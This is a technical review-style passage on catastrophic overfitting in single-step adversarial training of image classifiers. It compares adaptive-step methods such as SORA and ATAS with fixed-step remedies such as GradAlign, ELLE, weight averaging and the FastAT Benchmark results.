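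Teymourian and colleagues chose α₀ and β using PathMNIST, so SORA's large lead there does not show how well it performs on datasets not used for tuning. They also tuned several competing methods, but found no settings that matched SORA on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they ran SORA once without further tuning, and it reached 18.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM. SORA avoided a collapse on the other datasets too, but was not always the most robust fast method. With WideResNet-28 on Tiny ImageNet, it reached 14.31%, compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM.

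### Larger budgets and a weaker ATAS

Teymourian and colleagues also compared SORA with ATAS at several budgets on CIFAR-10. SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 was 66.86% at 4/255 and 48.64% at 8/255, compared with 61.53% and 41.91% for ATAS. At 16/255, ATAS fell to 8.86%, with large variation between seeds, while SORA kept 27.12%. N-FGSM, which uses a fixed step, reached 29.23% at that budget, so these results do not show that larger budgets require an adaptive step. SORA had higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM, at 67.66% compared with 61.20%.

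ATAS was much less robust in Teymourian and colleagues' test than in Huang and colleagues' experiments. With ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 38.06% under AutoAttack and 87.23% on clean images, compared with the 45.38% and 81.22% that Huang and colleagues reported. Lower robustness together with higher clean accuracy suggests that the training attack was weaker in Teymourian and colleagues' test. ATAS compares gradient norms with a fixed constant, so a difference in how the code scales the loss or the images could shorten its steps. SORA avoids this problem because it uses a ratio of two slopes, which does not change if both gradients are multiplied by the same number.

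### Vision transformers and the value of a second step

Experiments on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, again show that whether the step needs adapting depends on the training problem. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer reached 21.91% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with plain FGSM and 21.71% with SORA. PertAlign stayed close to 1, meaning the loss was almost linear along the step, so SORA had little to correct. On PathMNIST, FGSM training gave 8.02% and SORA 25.74%. Teymourian and colleagues regard these experiments as a feasibility test because transformers usually need much more training data.

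PGD-2 reached 43.09% with the same transformer on PathMNIST, over 17 points more than SORA, but it needs three forward and three backward passes per batch, while SORA needs two of each. Teymourian and colleagues acknowledge that multi-step training may be the better choice when computation is not a major concern.

SORA and PGD-2 both compute a gradient after the first step. PGD-2 uses it to choose a new sign for each pixel, while SORA uses it only to adjust the length of later steps. On CIFAR-10, where the loss stayed nearly linear, PreAct ResNet-18 reached 43.83% accuracy under AutoAttack with SORA and 42.30% with PGD-2. PGD-2 was more robust on PathMNIST, where the loss was more curved. This suggests that correcting the direction helps more when the loss is curved, which is also when a fixed step is risky. However, PGD-2's steps were also shorter, at 4/255 each, so the direction may not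 explain the whole difference.

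## Remedies and explanations that do not adapt the step

SORA kept its step at the cap for almost all of its CIFAR-10 training, and the network still did not collapse, so a step may not need to adapt as long as the loss stays nearly linear. Several methods keep the step fixed and prevent a collapse by adding penalties to the training loss or by resetting the weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues caused a collapse by changing the training images but not the step. If other factors can determine whether the same step leads to a collapse, its length is at most part of the cause.

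### Keeping the gradient aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion leave the FGSM attack unchanged and add a penalty to the training loss. Their method, GradAlign, rewards gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}},y;\theta)+\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

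The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, λ was 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. The penalty depends on the direction of the gradients but not on their size. Because the penalty contains gradients, each weight update has to differentiate through a gradient computation, which makes training about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

The table gives accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, averaged over five seeds. The networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs without early stopping.

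| Training method | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

With GradAlign, even full steps of 24/255 and 32/255 did not cause a collapse, although at 32/255 the network classified only 23% of clean images correctly. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong test, was 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, which confirms that the robustness is real. A shorter step does not always prevent collapse. At 16/255, PGD-2 training used steps of only 8/255 and still collapsed in some runs, and adding GradAlign prevented this. At 8/255, where PGD-2 did not collapse, GradAlign brought no gain.

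Andriushchenko and Flammarion also combined the full FGSM step with two older penalties. A penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient gave 46.69% at 8/255 but averaged only 13.64% at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so some runs probably collapsed. CURE, the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalizes ‖g′ − g‖₂², where g and g′ are the gradients at the start and end of the full step. It gave 47.25% at 8/255 and 25.38% at 16/255. Keeping the gradient from changing across the step therefore seems to matter more than keeping it small.

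CURE has a direct connection to overshooting. With p again standing for the signs of g, and d for the number of pixel values, the slope at the end of the step is

$$p^\top g'=\|g\|_1+p^\top(g'-g)\;\ge\;\|g\|_1-\sqrt{d}\,\|g'-g\|_2$$

The loss is therefore still rising at the end of the step whenever ‖g′ − g‖₂ is less than ‖g‖₁/√d. This is true for ReLU networks too, because the inequality doesn't use the Hessian.

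GradAlign is less directly related to the fixed step. In 3,072 dimensions, random noise matches about half of the gradient's signs, so it typically moves the image only about 1% of the way along the FGSM path. The penalty therefore hardly measures whether the loss peaks on that path. It mainly keeps the gradient from changing direction as the image moves in random directions, which helps give the FGSM step the right signs as well as a suitable length.

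The success of these penalties is evidence that curvature plays a role in catastrophic overfitting, but it does not show that the step must adapt. An adaptive method shortens the step when the loss peaks inside the budget, whereas a curvature penalty can keep the loss from peaking there, so that a fixed step does not overshoot. A penalty may also work by preventing the network from learning certain features, such as the noise-sensitive filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, so its success does not prove that overshooting caused the overfitting.

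GradAlign also fails in some settings. At a budget of 16/255, some runs with a small λ collapsed, although values between 0.25 and 4 all gave nearly the best accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' 2026 work on backdoors, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at the same budget. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues measured its accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.77%.

### A linearity penalty that needs only the loss

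ELLE also encourages a linear loss but avoids the slow second differentiation. With xₐ and x_b as two noisy copies of an image and x_c = (1−t)xₐ + t x_b as a random point between them, its penalty is

$$\Big(\ell(x_c)-(1-t)\,\ell(x_a)-t\,\ell(x_b)\Big)^2$$

For a quadratic loss, the expression in parentheses equals −½t(1−t)(x_b − xₐ)ᵀH(x_b − xₐ), so the penalty discourages curvature in random directions. In the FastAT Benchmark, training a CIFAR-10 network took Pan and Yao about half as long with ELLE as with GradAlign.

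ELLE was unreliable there. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Its average under a 50-step PGD attack was still 47.19%, so the run that failed under AutoAttack probably looked fairly robust under PGD.

On PathMNIST with ResNet-18, ELLE's fixed step also came close to SORA's adaptive one. Teymourian and colleagues measured 36.22% accuracy under AutoAttack for ELLE and 38.94% for SORA. With WideResNet-28, however, ELLE had exactly 18.64% accuracy on both clean and attacked images in every run, as it would if the network gave every image the same label. A linearity penalty can replace an adaptive step in some cases, but it can fail in a different way when it constrains the network too much.

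### Patterns added to the images

Before training, a network is nearly linear within the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, gradient alignment is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches, for any budget size. Training must therefore create the misalignment, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute to the features in the images.

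They added an artificial pattern to every CIFAR-10 image:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

The pattern v(y) depends only on the class y, and each of its pixel values is +1 or −1. β sets its strength, so β = 8/255 changes every pixel value by eight levels. The patterns consist of broad light and dark areas, which natural images also contain. Even a linear classifier could identify the class from a strong enough pattern.

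Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added patterns to images and trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on them with FGSM, at several budgets ε and pattern strengths β. Without the patterns, training did not collapse at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255. Patterns much weaker than the budget made little difference, because the network did not use them. Robust accuracy was high when the patterns were much stronger than the budget, because the network could classify the images from the patterns alone, even under attack. When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero. The patterns also caused collapses on CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-100, in a WideResNet, and with ℓ2 budgets.

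They tested each network on images with the correct patterns, with no patterns, and with the patterns of other classes to see which features it used. Here β was 8/255 and the budget was 6/255. A network without adversarial training classified almost all images correctly when the patterns were correct and almost none when they belonged to other classes, so it relied on the patterns alone. A PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original image content, and so did the FGSM-trained network, but only until the collapse.

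Using both kinds of features may require a curved loss. For example, an attack that changes pixels by six levels cannot erase an eight-level pattern, but light and dark areas in the image may already cancel part of it. In such images, a robust network has to rely more on other features, so the weight it gives to one feature must depend on another, which a linear function cannot do. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also prove that in some classification problems a robust classifier needs nonlinear features, although a simple classifier is enough for clean inputs.

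A control experiment supports this explanation. Before adding the patterns, it removed everything in the images that overlapped with them, so that the patterns alone could give robust classification. With this change, none of the previously tested combinations of β and ε caused a collapse, and curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD training.

They also trained simple classifiers to recognize the original images from the internal features of networks trained on the patterned ones. For the PGD-trained network, these classifiers became more accurate as curvature increased. For the FGSM-trained network, their accuracy rose at a similar rate, then declined after the collapse, although curvature stayed high.

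On this account, combining features makes the loss more curved until FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations. Training then resembles ordinary training, which favors the simple patterns. The step was 6/255 with and without the patterns, so its length alone cannot explain why the patterns caused a collapse. The account explains why the loss becomes curved, so it complements the curvature argument, which explains why FGSM then becomes a weak attack. Some of the increase in curvature also occurred under PGD training, which makes it less likely that overshooting produces all of it.

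There is less evidence for natural images, where nobody knows which features would act like the artificial patterns. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 with a low-pass filter raised the robust accuracy of FGSM-trained networks from 0.0% to 47.0% at a budget of 8/255, close to the 49.7% of PGD training on the same images. This again prevented a collapse without changing the step. At 16/255, robust accuracy stayed at zero even with the filter. GradAlign and N-FGSM could prevent the collapses that the artificial patterns induced, but they needed stronger settings for some pattern strengths.

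### Drift away from the average weights

Pan studies the network's weights to explain catastrophic overfitting. During training, Pan keeps a moving average of the weights, in which each new set counts for 0.05%. When the current weights of a plain FGSM run lost their robustness, PGD-10 accuracy with the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%.

The training loss barely changes along the straight line from the average weights to the collapsed ones, but robustness starts to drop sharply 60% to 80% of the way along. Pan concludes that random noise can move the weights out of the robust region and that nothing moves them back. One reason may be that the FGSM loss depends on a single attacked point per image, so the network can change elsewhere in the perturbation budget without affecting the loss much.

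The paper also argues mathematically that averaging cancels the drift, but the argument is flawed. The paper treats the drift as a random walk, whose mean squared distance grows in proportion to the number of updates T, and states that the squared distance of the running average shrinks as 1/T. The running average of a random walk also drifts, and its mean squared distance grows about a third as fast as the walk's.

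The averaged weights may have stayed robust because they lag behind the current weights. One hundred batches after a collapse begins, the weights from those batches make up only about 5% of the average. But this lag does not explain everything. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs from the FastAT Benchmark where the current weights collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven.

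Pan uses the averaged weights to undo a collapse. After each epoch, it measures PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images and, if accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its best value, replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. The attack uses a fixed step. Each pixel starts at plus or minus half the budget, moves by the full 8/255, and is then clipped. The network learns the labels from clean images, while two penalties keep its outputs on attacked images close to those on clean ones.

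All four CIFAR-10 runs with this method ended robust and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed and ended near 7.5%. However, only one of the four runs with the method triggered a reset. The other seed that had collapsed without the method stayed robust with no reset, so chance differences between the runs must explain why it did not collapse. Pan also notes that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

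Controls on the seed that did need a reset give better evidence, and they show that returning to the average in time rescued that run. With a threshold of eight points, the run finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of ten points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already begun to deteriorate, and the run finished at 7.94%. A reset at a fixed epoch, with no accuracy check, gave 49.99%.

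The reset did not work for plain FGSM training, the main case the step-size explanation addresses. Accuracy with the reset was 38.34%, about what the FastAT Benchmark reports for plain FGSM without it. Continuously pulling the weights toward their average gave 0.00%. Pan attributes this to a persistent push on the weights that moves their average too.

Curvature may explain why FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations, and the flat training loss may explain why training does not repair the damage. These explanations conflict only over what starts the collapse, and in plain FGSM training, steps that are too long could cause the persistent push.

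### Perturbations that reveal the label

A backdoor attack adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to training images so that a network learns to associate the pattern with a class. Zhao and colleagues suggest that FGSM perturbations become weak triggers. If the perturbations for a class share a pattern, the network can recognize the class from that pattern and no longer has to resist the attack. Kurakin and colleagues suspected in 2016 that FGSM perturbations reveal the label.

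To test this, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the gradient signs for each class and penalized perturbations that resembled it. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS had a final accuracy under AutoAttack of 0.00% without the penalty and 14.76% with it. However, the penalty may have helped for another reason. The sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty can affect the weights only if training uses a smoother substitute, which might stabilize the gradient in other ways. Their plots also show the perturbations of different classes overlapping more after the collapse than before it, whereas a strong class signal should separate them.

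They also found that collapsed networks had some convolutional weights far larger than the average for their layer. Penalizing these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs and gave 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. One epoch of training on clean images could bring a collapsed network back to stable training, but the collapse tended to recur.

This explanation is a more direct alternative to the curvature argument, because a perturbation of any length could reveal the label. It could also describe what a network learns after FGSM has stopped working, which would help explain why accuracy on FGSM images can exceed clean accuracy. The penalties don't distinguish between these possibilities.

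### Fixed and adaptive steps under one protocol

The FastAT Benchmark of Pan and Yao compares more than twenty training methods using the same networks, training schedule and data. Every method uses a budget of 8/255, label smoothing (which softens the target labels) and weight averaging. The network is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet. For some of these methods, the table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three seeds, and training time on CIFAR-10.

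| Training method | Step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of Kim and colleagues (SSAT) | chosen for each image | 38.33% | 18.83% | 11.94% | 2,121 s |
| ZeroGrad | fixed, but zero for some pixels | 45.94% | 25.00% | 18.15% | 1,924 s |
| FGSM | fixed | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM-RS | fixed | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | fixed | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 s |
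| GradAlign | fixed | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 s |
| ELLE | fixed | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 2,943 s |
| LIET | fixed | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | several steps | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 s |

LIET, which removes label information during training, came within half a point of PGD training on CIFAR-10 in little more than a third of the time. A single-step method therefore does not need to adapt its step to be about as robust as PGD training. GradAlign was also robust on all three datasets, but on Tiny ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, more than the 28,573 seconds of PGD training with averaging, so it lost the speed advantage of single-step training.

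The search was among the least robust methods in the benchmark. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 51.46% under a 50-step PGD attack to 38.33% under AutoAttack, a drop of 13 points, compared with about 5 for N-FGSM. This result is evidence against training on the first misclassified point, but not against adaptive steps in general. The benchmark does not include ATAS, SORA, MultiGrad or ATSS, and the search is the only method tested that chooses a step by evaluating the network along the perturbation.

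The benchmark also does not show how often each method collapses. Pan and Yao evaluate the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, which usually comes from before a collapse, and averaging the weights hides some collapses entirely. Plain FGSM scores 37.28%, although Pan saw it collapse between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs under the same protocol. Pan identified 11 collapsed runs on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100 from the benchmark's published training curves, but did not say which methods they used. A large spread between seeds, such as ELLE's on CIFAR-10, is only an indirect sign of collapse.

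SORA cannot be placed in this ranking because Teymourian and colleagues tested it on a different network, used the training setup of Wong and colleagues, and did not include LIET or the search. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about six points below LIET's in the benchmark. N-FGSM appears in both comparisons and scored about four points higher in the benchmark, so the change in protocol alone raised its accuracy by that much. The effect on SORA could be larger or smaller, because label smoothing changes the loss whose slopes determine the step.

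The choice of datasets also affects the ranking. GradAlign was far ahead of ELLE on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark but far behind it on PathMNIST, which the benchmark does not include. On TissueMNIST, another medical dataset outside the benchmark, Teymourian and colleagues measured 48.15% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM, 47.06% for SORA and 0.00% for ATAS, all with PreAct ResNet-18. N-FGSM's fixed step with enough noise worked slightly better than SORA's estimated step, and ATAS's adaptive step did not prevent a collapse.
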